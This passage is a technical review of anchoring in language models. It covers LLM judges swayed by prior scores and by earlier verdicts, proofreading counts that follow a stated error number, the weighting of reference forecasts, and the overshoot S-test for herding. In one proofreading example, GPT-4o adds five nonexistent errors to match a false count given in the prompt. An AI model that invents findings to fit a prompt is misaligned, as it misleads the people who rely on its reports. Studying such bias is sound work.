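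With a spread this wide, a single index describes one model, one prompt and one question, and is little evidence about language models in general. Anchoring could still be real, because the combined results could vary this widely even if every model had a stable index for every question. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who reports human-like anchoring in three models from different families. The researcher could have selected those three from a grid in which most results don't show human-like anchoring, so the agreement between them may not show that the finding is robust.

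Even the number of answer options can reverse the apparent direction of an anchor's effect. When Owusu and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Qwen model only two options, the low anchor raised its expected value by about 11% of the range and the high anchor lowered it by 42%, which looks like strong repulsion. With nine options, the same model moved 14% toward the low anchor and 20% toward the high one.

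Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means committing to a design in advance. The case for it is stronger with language models than in psychology, because running another version of an experiment on a model takes seconds and costs pennies. If an anchor had no effect, a researcher who tried 20 independent versions would have a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the rules for discarding answers, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

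The model version belongs on that list because results can differ between versions. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay grading, an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. One version also became unavailable partway through the study.

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing a version after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the chosen version representative. To support a general claim, they need to register a range of prompts, questions and models and report the results for all of them.

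### Earlier scores shown to model judges

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. If a text fails, they have it revised and graded again, and the earlier score may still be in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how such a score affects the new grade. Eight models graded the same 20 texts under each of three conditions, on a scale from 0 to 5 with 4.0 as the pass mark. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second added a statement that the text was a revision. The third also included an attempt number and a prior score, drawn at random from 0 to 3.99.

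Across about 185,000 valid answers, the full set of additions lowered the average score in seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no detectable change. The bounded scale doesn't seem to fully explain these drops, because most scores that started between 3.0 and 4.5 also fell.

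A closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing gives some idea of how much of the effect came from calling the text a revision. The average score was 5.00 for the text alone, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave the attempt number and prior score. Calling the text a revision therefore lowered the average by 0.20 points, and adding the attempt number and prior score together lowered it by another 0.44. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that separating the effects of those two would require a matched prompt with an irrelevant number.

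If the prior score acts as an anchor, a prior score of 1.0 should pull the new score lower than a prior score of 3.9 does. The creative text showed little sign of this. The probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 4 rose from 7% to 100%, almost regardless of which prior score the prompt contained, though the digits after the decimal point could still have varied. GPT-4.1 behaved as if any failing score were a warning sign. On a summary, by contrast, its score rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the prior score, which is an anchoring index of 0.27.

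The summary also shows how a standard anchoring test can miss an effect. When Kapetanovic and colleagues added an instruction to disregard prior scores and other revision data, the slope fell from 0.27 to about zero, so comparing high and low anchors would have shown no effect. But the prior-score prompts still lowered the average by 0.46 points, against 0.43 without the instruction, which can be seen only by comparing them with the control that had no prior score. Asking the model to analyse each criterion before scoring increased both the slope, to 0.51, and the drop, to 0.63 points.

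The drop may not be attraction. The prior scores were random, but the judge had no way to know this. A text that has failed before is more likely to be bad, so a careful judge might mark it down a little. Every prior score was also a failing one, and the researchers had screened the texts to be moderately good, so the number shown was always below what the text would otherwise be expected to get. It would be useful to also test a prior score of 4.9 on a mediocre text, because attraction predicts that the new score should rise.

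Kapetanovic and colleagues had human labels for another task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted messages from marketing campaigns into three compliance categories. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these on its own and about the same share, 23.0%, when told that it was re-evaluating them, but only 11.3% when it also saw the old label. However, all of these old labels were wrong, so even a model that relied on the earlier classifier only as much as its overall accuracy justified would have done worse on these messages after seeing them.

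### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A judge can also be influenced by its own earlier verdicts, even when it sees no score. Psychologists call a shift toward the surrounding context assimilation and a shift away from it contrast. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) looked for both in twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier items with verdicts. These earlier verdicts were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

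The paper's abstract describes a pull toward the history's prevailing verdict, but its figures point elsewhere. Temkit's score for a skewed history is the probability of the history's main verdict after the history, minus the probability of that verdict in a fresh conversation. For a balanced history, the score tracks "no". A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means that "no" became less likely. The average scores translate as follows:

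| History | Temkit's score | Change in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and a history of mostly "no" increased it the most. Other results in the paper are consistent with this reading. In a separate test of GPT-4.1 Nano on code review, the probability of "yes" started at 0.13 and rose after both kinds of skewed history. In one example, the same model judged a rude comment inappropriate ten times out of ten in a fresh conversation, but appropriate ten times out of ten after ten turns of mostly negative verdicts.

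Compared with a fresh conversation, the mostly-"yes" history seems to cause assimilation and the mostly-"no" history seems to cause contrast. A general push toward "yes" explains most of both effects. Comparing the two skewed histories with each other leaves a contrast of about 6 points.

One possible reason is that the verdicts in the histories were accurate. Temkit classed two-thirds of the test items as deserving a "yes", and models with no examples may have been too strict. The history's main verdict became 5.5 points more likely when it matched the answer Temkit had assigned to an item, and 11.6 points less likely when it conflicted with that answer. Both changes are toward the assigned answer, as expected if the models had learned the standard from the examples. However, some of the assigned answers are only conventions, because Temkit coded every borderline item as "yes".

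The content of the history mattered more than its length. Five turns had about the same effect as fifty, but for GPT-4.1 Nano on code review, fifty turns of balanced verdicts raised the probability of "yes" by about 30 points, while fifty turns of factual questions, such as the capital of France, raised it by about 5. As in Owusu and Feldman's experiment, answers moved most when the model was initially unsure. Temkit's score averaged −0.135 on items where the model's fresh verdicts varied a lot and −0.041 on items where they never varied.

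### Error counts that follow the prompt

In a proofreading task, some models followed a displayed number closely. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages in which an annotator had marked between three and seven errors. One prompt asked only whether the text had errors. Others stated that it had an exact number of errors, which was correct, two too high or two too low, and told the model to find them. The high and low figures differed by four, so dividing the change in the reported count by four gives the anchoring index:

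| Model | Average error in count, no number shown | Change from low to high figure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | 3.29 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models tested with a displayed number in these experiments. Newer models have since replaced them, but the table gives little reason to think that improvements in models alone remove the effect. GPT-5.4 followed the number nearly as closely as the much older GPT-4o, and the difference between developers was far larger. The Gemini models missed two or three errors per passage regardless of the prompt, so their low indexes don't show better judgment.

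An index of 0.9 here reflects compliance with the prompt as much as anchoring, because the prompt asserted the count as a fact and gave an instruction that depended on it. Yang accepts that the design can't separate anchoring from imitation or from following instructions. But unlike a model asked about an invented commodity, these models had the passage to check and could have reported a different count. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one genuine error when it was given no number. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five unsupported ones, four of them for nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

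GPT-5.4's results show why a displayed number's effect on the answer should be measured separately from its effect on accuracy. With no number shown, the model overcounted errors by 7.3 on average. When the prompt overstated the count by two, the model repeated the false figure every time, which reduced its overcount to two. The total became more accurate, but the individual corrections matched the annotator's slightly less well than with no number shown.

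## How far an estimate should move toward an informative number

A displayed number is often more accurate than the model's own estimate, and in those cases the model should move toward it. Suppose a model would have predicted a high of 70°F for tomorrow, and the prompt contains a weather service's forecast of 60°F. The model should probably lower its estimate, but how much is less obvious.

Researchers who study advice measure such movement with a simple ratio:

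weight on the reference = (f − m) / (r − m)

If the model answers 64 after seeing the 60, the weight is (64 − 70) / (60 − 70), or 0.6. A model that ignores the reference has a weight of 0, and one that adopts it has a weight of 1. The weight is above 1 if the answer moves past the reference and negative if the answer moves away from it.

Psychologists call this ratio the weight of advice. In their usual experiment, a person estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and can revise their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

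Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational weight to give independent advice, and by that standard people seem to rely too much on their own judgment. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found the same tendency even when the experimenters told people how accurate they and their adviser were.

An average weight can hide very different behaviour (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*). A weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way, or that 30% of people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. With language models, random variation in m can also distort the ratio and make estimates appear drawn toward the reference value when they are not.

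### The weight that minimises error

Let a be the standard deviation of the model's error without the reference, b the standard deviation of the reference's error, and c the correlation between the two errors. A combined estimate that puts weight w on the reference is (1 − w)m + wr. If neither estimate is biased, its expected squared error is:

(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)cab

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

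w = (a² − cab) / (a² + b² − 2cab)

This is the two-forecast case of the optimal weights that Bates and Granger published in 1969, which Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) describe in *Forecast combinations*. If the model's error has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the weather service's has one of 5, the results are:

| Correlation c | Best weight w | Best estimate if m = 70 and r = 60 | Standard deviation of its error |
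|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 62 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 60 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 56.7 | 4.5 |

When the two sources are equally reliable, the best weight is 0.5 for any correlation below 1 between their errors. The correlation only affects how much averaging helps. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error by 29% when the errors are independent, but by only 5% when their correlation is 0.8.

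The formula assumes errors average out to zero. If the weather service's forecasts were usually 3 degrees too warm, one would have to subtract the 3 degrees first. It also assumes that the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size and is the same whether the estimate is too high or too low. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that the best weights can change a lot when errors in one direction are penalized more.

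The formula also gives one weight for a whole set of questions. On a particular question, a model that has just read important news may be right to rely on the reference less than usual. The weighted average is therefore a benchmark for p, but p can reflect information that the average leaves out.

### Why the best estimate can lie beyond the reference

A weight of 1.33 lowers the estimate to 56.7 when the model's forecast is 70 and the weather service's is 60. Moving past the service's forecast can make sense if both relied on the same report of an approaching warm front and the model relied on it more. When such reports exaggerate, both forecasts are too warm, and the model's is further off.

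With a correlation of 0.8, when the weather service's forecast is off by 1 degree, the model's estimate is off by an average of 1.6 degrees in the same direction (c × a/b). So if the model's estimate is 10 degrees above the service's, the service's forecast is probably too warm as well, by 3.3 degrees on average. Subtracting this from the service's forecast of 60 gives 56.7.

The best estimate lies beyond the reference when the correlation c exceeds b/a, which is 0.5 here. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the same condition. If the reference is less reliable than the model's own estimate, a high enough correlation makes w negative, and the model should move away from the reference.

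In practice, it is hard to know when to do this. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) found in *Too similar to combine?* that weights below 0 or above 1 arise when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that estimates of the weights are then very imprecise. For example, if a is 10 and c is 0.95, the best weight is 1.45 when b is 9 but about −0.38 when b is 11. Slightly misjudging the reference's reliability could therefore make a forecaster move a long way in the wrong direction.

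Forecasters usually keep a combined estimate between its two sources by not allowing negative weights on either. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) explains that negative weights can cancel shared errors but can also be unstable. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages often beat estimated optimal weights. A model that stops at the reference may therefore be sensibly cautious, even when the formula gives an estimate beyond it.

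### Why errors are likely to be correlated

A model's estimate and a market price often depend on the same news. If both rely on a misleading article, their errors will be in the same direction. When the reference comes from another language model, the two models may also share much of their training data.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured this overlap for three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro suggests shared training data and similar methods of training on human feedback as causes.

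Some of this correlation comes from luck, because every sensible forecaster's probability turns out too low when an unlikely event happens. If this luck is unrelated to the forecasters' other errors, it adds the same amount to a², b² and cab, and cancels out of the formula for w. So a high correlation on yes-or-no questions doesn't by itself show that a model should go past the reference.

The errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet had a correlation of 0.82. Spiro's figures imply that, once each model's average bias is removed, GPT-4o should have put a weight of about 0.61 on Claude's forecast. The combined forecast would have had only about 6% less squared error than Claude's alone, because the models made mostly the same mistakes.

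Markets and forecasting communities could also share models' errors if their participants consult models. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear effect, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

### When an observed weight shows bias

Call the observed weight v. It depends on k and w in the same way as the anchoring index for an informative number, 1 − k + kw, so:

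k = (1 − v) / (1 − w)

The k for an observed weight therefore depends on w, which in turn depends on a, b and c. The model that moved from 70 to 64 had an observed weight of 0.6, which could mean any of the following:

| Reliability and correlation | Best estimate | k | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b, any c below 1 | 65 | 0.8 | attraction |
| a = 10, b = 5, c = 0 | 62 | 2.0 | repulsion |
| a = 10, b = 5, c = 0.8 | 56.7 | −1.2 | on the wrong side of the reference |

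To tell whether an observed weight shows bias, one must know how reliable both sources are and how much their errors overlap. With enough resolved questions, an analyst can estimate the best weight, w, as the slope from regressing y − m on r − m. *AIA Forecaster* reports a similar estimate, a mixture that gave market prices about two-thirds of the weight. The overshoot test doesn't require knowing the overlap, because it compares the final answer directly with the outcome.

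### Giving the same number different labels

Two kinds of experiment avoid part of the problem without needing resolved outcomes. In one, the experimenter keeps the number the same and changes its stated source.

Jhang's comparison of random and reliable labels, described earlier, is an experiment of this kind. These are the results for four model configurations on 50 factual questions:

| Model | Index, random source | Index, reliable source | Difference (95% interval) |
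|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |

The first three configurations mostly ignored random numbers and gave some weight to apparently reliable ones. The results for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120B were too noisy to interpret. Jhang treats all these differences as descriptive because the study's confirmatory tests did not cover them.

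Gemini's high setting may have been unaffected by both labels because it could already answer the questions. It answered 80% of a preliminary set correctly. It did respond to sources in another of Jhang's experiments, in which the models estimated the probability that one of two options was better for a person. Changing which option an informed adviser recommended shifted this probability by 72 percentage points for Gemini's high setting and by 50 to 66 for the other three configurations. Moving a randomly assigned "status quo" label from one option to the other shifted it by less than one point in all four.

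Older models distinguished less between sources. *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024) found that stating a source's authority or confidence had only a small effect on Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that the same answer has more influence when it is credited to human experts than when it is credited to other language models.

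A label experiment can show that a model distinguishes between sources, but not that it gives either one the right weight. The word "reliable" doesn't specify how large the source's errors are or whether they are correlated with the model's own, so a difference of 0.46 could be too large or too small.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

When a source's accuracy is stated, we can calculate how far an estimate should move toward its answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that a fictitious adviser, described as another language model trained on the same data, had chosen the same option or the other one. They stated the adviser's accuracy, which was between 50% and 100%.

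The standard was Bayes' rule. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by 1.095 times the ideal amount. When the adviser disagreed, it fell by 2.58 times the ideal amount and ended up 30 percentage points too low on average.

These results are for prompts that hid Gemma's first answer. When the prompt showed that answer, Gemma's confidence after disagreement was about 9 points too high instead. Showing the model its earlier estimate can therefore reverse the apparent bias, so an experimenter who measures m should decide in advance whether to leave that estimate in the conversation.

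The Bayesian calculation also treats the adviser's errors as independent of Gemma's, although the prompt said that both models had the same training data. Suppose Gemma is right on 75% of questions and the adviser on 90%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 67.5% of questions, and Gemma is right in 25% of their disagreements. If their errors overlap enough that both are right on 72% of questions, Gemma is right in 14% of disagreements, so it should lose more confidence than the Bayesian calculation implies.

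This could justify some of the larger drops, but only when the adviser is more accurate than Gemma. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question does no better than chance, and overlap would only make Gemma more likely to be right when they disagree. Gemma clearly overreacted to this adviser, since it still usually switched to the adviser's answer when its own initial confidence was below about 77%.

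### Using a measured reliability

A financial questionnaire provides a more realistic case, because researchers can measure how reliable people's answers are. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examined how much language models change the share of stocks they recommend when a client states a different tolerance for risk. In survey data, the reliability of the stated answer was 0.47, so slightly less than half of the variation in answers reflected real differences in attitude. Other facts in the client's profile already explained 21% of the variation. The proper weight on the new information in the answer was therefore:

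(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

The models gave the stated answer far more weight than it warranted. The weight was 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.89 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and between 0.96 and 1.00 for five models from other developers, including GPT-6.1 Sol. In terms of k, Sonnet 5.5's estimates stayed only about a third of the proper distance from the stated answer, and the other models' estimates stayed even closer to it.

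This is better evidence of attraction than a high weight alone, because the study estimated how reliable the answer was and how much it overlapped with the rest of the profile. But the study had to assume that each model's advice under an explicit instruction shows how the model would use a client's true attitude.

### Making small random changes to the number

The other partial remedy is to add a small random amount to the displayed number. An experimenter could take the weather service's forecast of 60 and show the model either 58 or 62. If the average answer is 2.4 degrees higher after 62 than after 58, the model's weight on the number is 2.4/4, or 0.6.

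This is an anchoring experiment that uses a real forecast. The random change is unrelated to the news, so shared news can't explain the result. The experimenter also doesn't need to measure m.

The result is still v rather than w. The model cannot separate the random part of the number from the rest, so a response of 0.6 is not an error in itself.

The changes need to be small because they make the displayed number less reliable. In the example with independent errors, adding or subtracting 2 degrees lowers the best weight only from 0.80 to 0.78. But small changes require many answers. If answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the experimenter needs about 310 answers at each displayed value to measure the weight with a standard error of 0.1. A model that rounds its answers to the nearest 5 degrees may also appear not to respond to the changes at all.

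### Forecasts anchored on the analysts' consensus

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, the earnings study described earlier, shows that moving estimates toward expert forecasts doesn't establish how much weight those forecasts deserve. Anchoring brought more of the models' forecasts inside the analysts' range but increased their average error. The models saw the analysts' consensus in both conditions. One prompt asked for a forecast, while the other asked for an adjustment to the consensus and told the models to keep it close to zero unless the filing provided strong evidence. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the answer format and this instruction, not the effect of showing the consensus.

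The increase in error is also hard to interpret. The average absolute error in forecast earnings per share rose by 10.8, although the prompt limited adjustments to 3 in either direction. If the models' adjustments stayed within that limit, the consensus must have been off by at least 7.8 on average. That is so large for quarterly earnings per share that a few extreme cases probably account for most of the average.

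Comparisons with individual analysts are less sensitive to such cases. Anchoring raised the share of forecasts that beat the median analyst by only 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance, so the typical forecast may not have become much worse. The share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points. Forecasts that move toward the middle are likely to beat the best analyst less often, because the best analyst on a given company has often departed from the consensus in the right direction.

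There are no forecasts from before the models saw the consensus, so we can't calculate how much weight they gave it. Showing each model a consensus a few cents higher or lower would have measured that weight in both formats. Comparing forecasts made without the consensus with reported earnings would then have shown how much weight they should have given it.

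## The overshoot and undershoot test

With enough resolved questions, a researcher can test for attraction or repulsion without knowing how much weight the reference deserves. In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) developed such a test for stock analysts, who can see other analysts' earnings forecasts before they publish their own. The test requires the reference, the reported estimate and the outcome for each question.

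Suppose a forecaster reports the median of their beliefs, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. If those beliefs are sound, the estimate will be too high half the time and too low half the time. This should hold separately for estimates above and below the reference, because the forecaster already knew the reference. If the estimates above the reference were too high 60% of the time, the forecaster could have improved them by moving them down.

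Attraction and repulsion both upset this balance. Suppose a weather service's forecast of 60°F is the reference and the best estimate is 70°F:

```
Attraction     r = 60 ------- f = 65 ------- p = 70
Correct use    r = 60 ---------------------- p = f = 70
Repulsion      r = 60 ---------------------- p = 70 ------- f = 75
```

The temperature is equally likely to turn out above or below 70. The attracted estimate of 65 overshoots when the temperature falls below 65, which happens less than half the time. The repelled estimate of 75 overshoots more than half the time.

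Below the reference, the directions reverse. If the best estimate is 50, an attracted estimate might be 55, which will undershoot the actual temperature less than half the time, while a repelled estimate of 45 will undershoot it more than half the time. Attraction therefore makes overshooting less frequent above the reference and undershooting less frequent below it, and repulsion makes both more frequent.

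### Calculating S

The S-statistic is the average of the two frequencies:

S = ½ × (overshoots above the reference / N₊ + undershoots below the reference / N₋)

N₊ is the number of estimates above the reference and N₋ is the number below it, leaving out estimates equal to the reference or the outcome. A value below 0.5 suggests attraction, and a value above 0.5 suggests repulsion.

If the estimates are unbiased and independent, each has a one-half chance of overshooting, which gives the first frequency a variance of 1/(4N₊) and the second a variance of 1/(4N₋). Averaging two independent frequencies divides the sum of their variances by four:

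variance of S = (1/16) × (1/N₊ + 1/N₋)

Suppose a model gives 200 estimates above the reference, of which 84 overshoot, and 150 below it, of which 69 undershoot. The frequencies are 0.42 and 0.46, so S is 0.44. The standard error is about 0.027, so S is about 2.2 standard errors below 0.5. An unbiased forecaster would get a result this far from 0.5 about 3% of the time.

Smaller biases take a lot of data to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an S of 0.45 at the usual 5% significance level, the gap of 0.05 from 0.5 must be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes roughly 390 independent questions on each side of the reference. An S of 0.40 takes about 100 per side.

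### What a given value means

S depends on how often estimates miss in each direction, so it doesn't directly measure k, the fraction of the proper distance that an estimate keeps. The weather example from the previous section shows how the two are related. If the two errors are independent (so that the best weight on the service's forecast is 0.8) and normally distributed, S takes these values:

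| Weight the model puts on the service's forecast | k | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 5 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 (best weight) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

The test is better at detecting repulsion than attraction here. A model whose estimates don't depend on the service's forecast has an S of 0.85, but even one whose estimates are extremely close to the forecast has an S of about 0.35. When an estimate almost equals the reference, whether it overshoots depends mostly on the service's error and much less on which side of the reference the estimate is on.

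An S above 0.5 can also come from estimates on the wrong side of the reference. When the two errors had a correlation of 0.8, the best estimate lay beyond the service's forecast, and a model that put a weight of 0.6 on that forecast would have an S of about 0.77. A high S therefore shows only that estimates should move toward the reference, and possibly past it.

### What the averaging protects against

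Bernhardt and colleagues designed the test to withstand several problems that had undermined earlier ones, including information shared among analysts. *Experts' earning forecasts* inferred herding because stock analysts' forecasts were much closer to one another than to the actual earnings, and argued that only copying could explain this. But shared information could produce the same pattern. Shared information doesn't bias S, because each honest estimate still has an even chance of overshooting. However, it makes S less precise than the variance formula implies, since estimates based on the same information tend to miss in the same direction.

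Common shocks have a similar effect on precision, but they usually cancel out of S. Suppose an unexpected boom raises most companies' earnings. Forecasts above the consensus might then overshoot only 40% of the time, while those below it undershoot 60% of the time, leaving the average at 0.5. The shock cancels only if it affects both groups equally. If the forecasts above the consensus were mostly for oil companies and those below it mostly for airlines, a jump in the oil price could raise the first group's earnings and lower the second's. Both frequencies would fall, and the result would look like attraction.

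General optimism cancels in the same way. If a model's estimates are all 3 units too high, the extra overshoots above the reference offset the missing undershoots below it. A consistent difference between the figure analysts forecast and the one researchers record also cancels, for instance if analysts leave out one-off costs that official earnings include.

But the cancellation requires outcomes to be about equally uncertain on both sides. Suppose the standard deviation of the outcome is 10 units for questions where the estimate is above the reference and 3 units where it is below. An estimate 3 units above the expected outcome then overshoots 62% of the time in the first group and undershoots only 16% of the time in the second. S is 0.39, which looks like strong attraction even though the reference had no effect. Researchers should report both frequencies as well as S, because attraction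 should push both below 50%, and in this example only the undershoot frequency is below 50%.

S counts a miss of 100 units the same as a miss of 1, so outliers have little influence on it. But it doesn't measure how serious the errors are. For example, a forecaster who is 1 unit too high half the time and 20 units too low the other half has an S of 0.5 if this pattern is the same on both sides of the reference.

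A forecaster might also report the mean instead of the median. When a few very high outcomes are possible, the mean is above the median, and an honest estimate of the mean might overshoot 60% of the time. Again, this raises one frequency and lowers the other, so the two changes cancel. They don't cancel if the long tail points away from the reference on both sides. Both frequencies are then 60%, and the honest forecaster appears to be repelled.

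Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, add that the variance formula is conservative, because the variance is largest when both frequencies are 0.5. But with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, the true standard error is only 2% below the formula's, which is far too little to make up for estimates that aren't independent.

### The forecaster must have seen the reference

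The test also allows for information that arrives during the forecasting period. An analyst who publishes late knows more than one who publishes early, but an honest estimate from either has an even chance of overshooting, given what that analyst knew. This argument works only if the analyst knew the reference.

*Inflation Forecasts and Forecaster Herding* (Pierdzioch, Reid and Gupta, 2014) shows that the choice of reference can change the test's result. It first compares monthly forecasts of South African inflation with the previous month's consensus, which every forecaster could have known. Of the 1,426 forecasts above that consensus, 619 overshot, and of the 1,234 below it, 481 undershot. These frequencies, 0.43 and 0.39, give an S of 0.41, which suggests attraction. When the current month's consensus was the reference instead, S rose above 0.5.

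The second result is hard to interpret because no forecaster knew the full current consensus. Suppose ten honest forecasters have slightly different information and none has seen the others' estimates. Some estimates will be above the group's average partly because the information behind them was too optimistic, so they will overshoot more than half the time. S will be above 0.5 even though nobody tried to stand out.

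### Several answers to one question

The variance formula assumes that estimates are independent, but estimates of the same quantity share one outcome. If an inflation figure is unexpectedly low, nearly all the forecasts of it may overshoot.

Counting a language model's repeated answers separately can inflate the number of overshoots or undershoots. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared models' running estimates of economic figures with the consensus of professional forecasters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an inflation estimate of 2.5% for 143 consecutive hours. Counting each hour separately would turn one estimate of one figure into 143 overshoots or 143 undershoots.

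If a model answers each question q times, and c is the correlation between two answers to the same question in whether they overshoot, then n answers in total are worth about n / (1 + (q − 1)c) independent ones. With 40 questions, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.8, the 400 answers are worth about 49 independent ones, so repeating questions is no substitute for adding new ones.

### What the test has found in professional forecasters

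Most studies that use the test find repulsion. Bernhardt and colleagues found that stock analysts' forecasts moved too far from the consensus, toward the analysts' private information. *Do German security analysts herd?* found that about 60% of German earnings forecasts between 1994 and 2005 were above both the consensus and the reported earnings or below both, which corresponds to an S of roughly 0.6. *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2012) reports repulsion among forecasters in most industrial economies.

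The study of housing starts, the number of new homes on which construction begins, also found a high S in more than 20,000 forecasts for three countries. But those forecasters submitted simultaneously and may not have known the consensus, so this result may partly have the same cause as the high S in South Africa.

Central banks' inflation targets avoid this problem because they are public. Pierdzioch and Rülke (2013), in *Do inflation targets anchor inflation expectations?*, used the target as the reference in 22 countries and found that forecasts in many of them were too far from the target. Of these studies, this one is the most like showing a number to a language model, because every forecaster could see the same fixed figure.

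The evidence from exchange-rate forecasts is more mixed. Allayioti and Garratt calculated S for individual forecasters of nine currencies against the US dollar and found that about 77% of the values were above 0.5. They also used a regression adapted from *Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) to test whether each forecaster's errors were related to the distance from the consensus. They found no significant bias in 51% of cases, repulsion in 31% and attraction in 18%. Most of the forecasters were less accurate than a forecast of no change in the exchange rate. Allayioti and Garratt think that differences between forecasters come mainly from differing views and noise. Noise alone can raise S, because it can both put an estimate above the consensus and make it too high.

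Economists often explain repulsion by incentives. A forecaster gets little credit for being right when everyone else agrees, but may win an award for being right alone. Broughton and Lobo (2017), in *Herding and Anchoring in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked an award-winning analyst why he sent forecasts to the news service Bloomberg, and he answered "Pride, publicity, and career advancement". Language models don't have careers, so this explanation gives no reason to expect repulsion in their estimates.

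### The dispute over last month's figure

Broughton and Lobo used the test on forecasts of the Purchasing Managers' Index, a monthly measure of US manufacturing activity. They had 11,842 forecasts from 224 firms and used the previous month's index as the reference. Of the forecasts above the reference, 53.1% overshot, and of those below it, 59.3% undershot. S was 0.5617, which suggests that forecasters moved too far from the previous month's value.

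The earlier study by Campbell and Sharpe had found the opposite for most of the economic figures it covered. Their test is a regression based on the size of the errors. From the equation f = r + k(p − r), it follows that:

p − f = ((1 − k)/k) × (f − r)

If forecasters are attracted to the previous month's value, the error y − f should tend to have the same sign as f − r, and the slope of the error on f − r, called the residual slope, should be (1 − k)/k. For consumer confidence, the residual slope was 0.71, which implies a k of about 0.6.

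The two studies' results for this index are closer than their conclusions suggest. It was one of only two series for which Campbell and Sharpe did not find significant anchoring in their main results. When they dropped months that followed unusually large changes in the index, the slope doubled to 0.44 and became significant, implying a k of about 0.7. Because this result depends so much on a few months, it isn't strong evidence of attraction.

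Broughton and Lobo's evidence of repulsion is also weaker than it looks. The variance formula puts their S about 13 standard errors above 0.5, but the forecasts concerned only 191 monthly figures. If all the forecasts for a month had missed in the same direction, S would be only about 1.7 standard errors above 0.5. The yearly results suggest that the forecasts were far from independent, unless the bias changed enormously from year to year. S rose from 0.34 in 2003 to 0.67 in 2004, but sampling error in independent forecasts would usually move a yearly figure by only about 0.02. The average of the 16 yearly figures is 0.547, with a standard error of about 0.021, so some weak evidence of repulsion remains.

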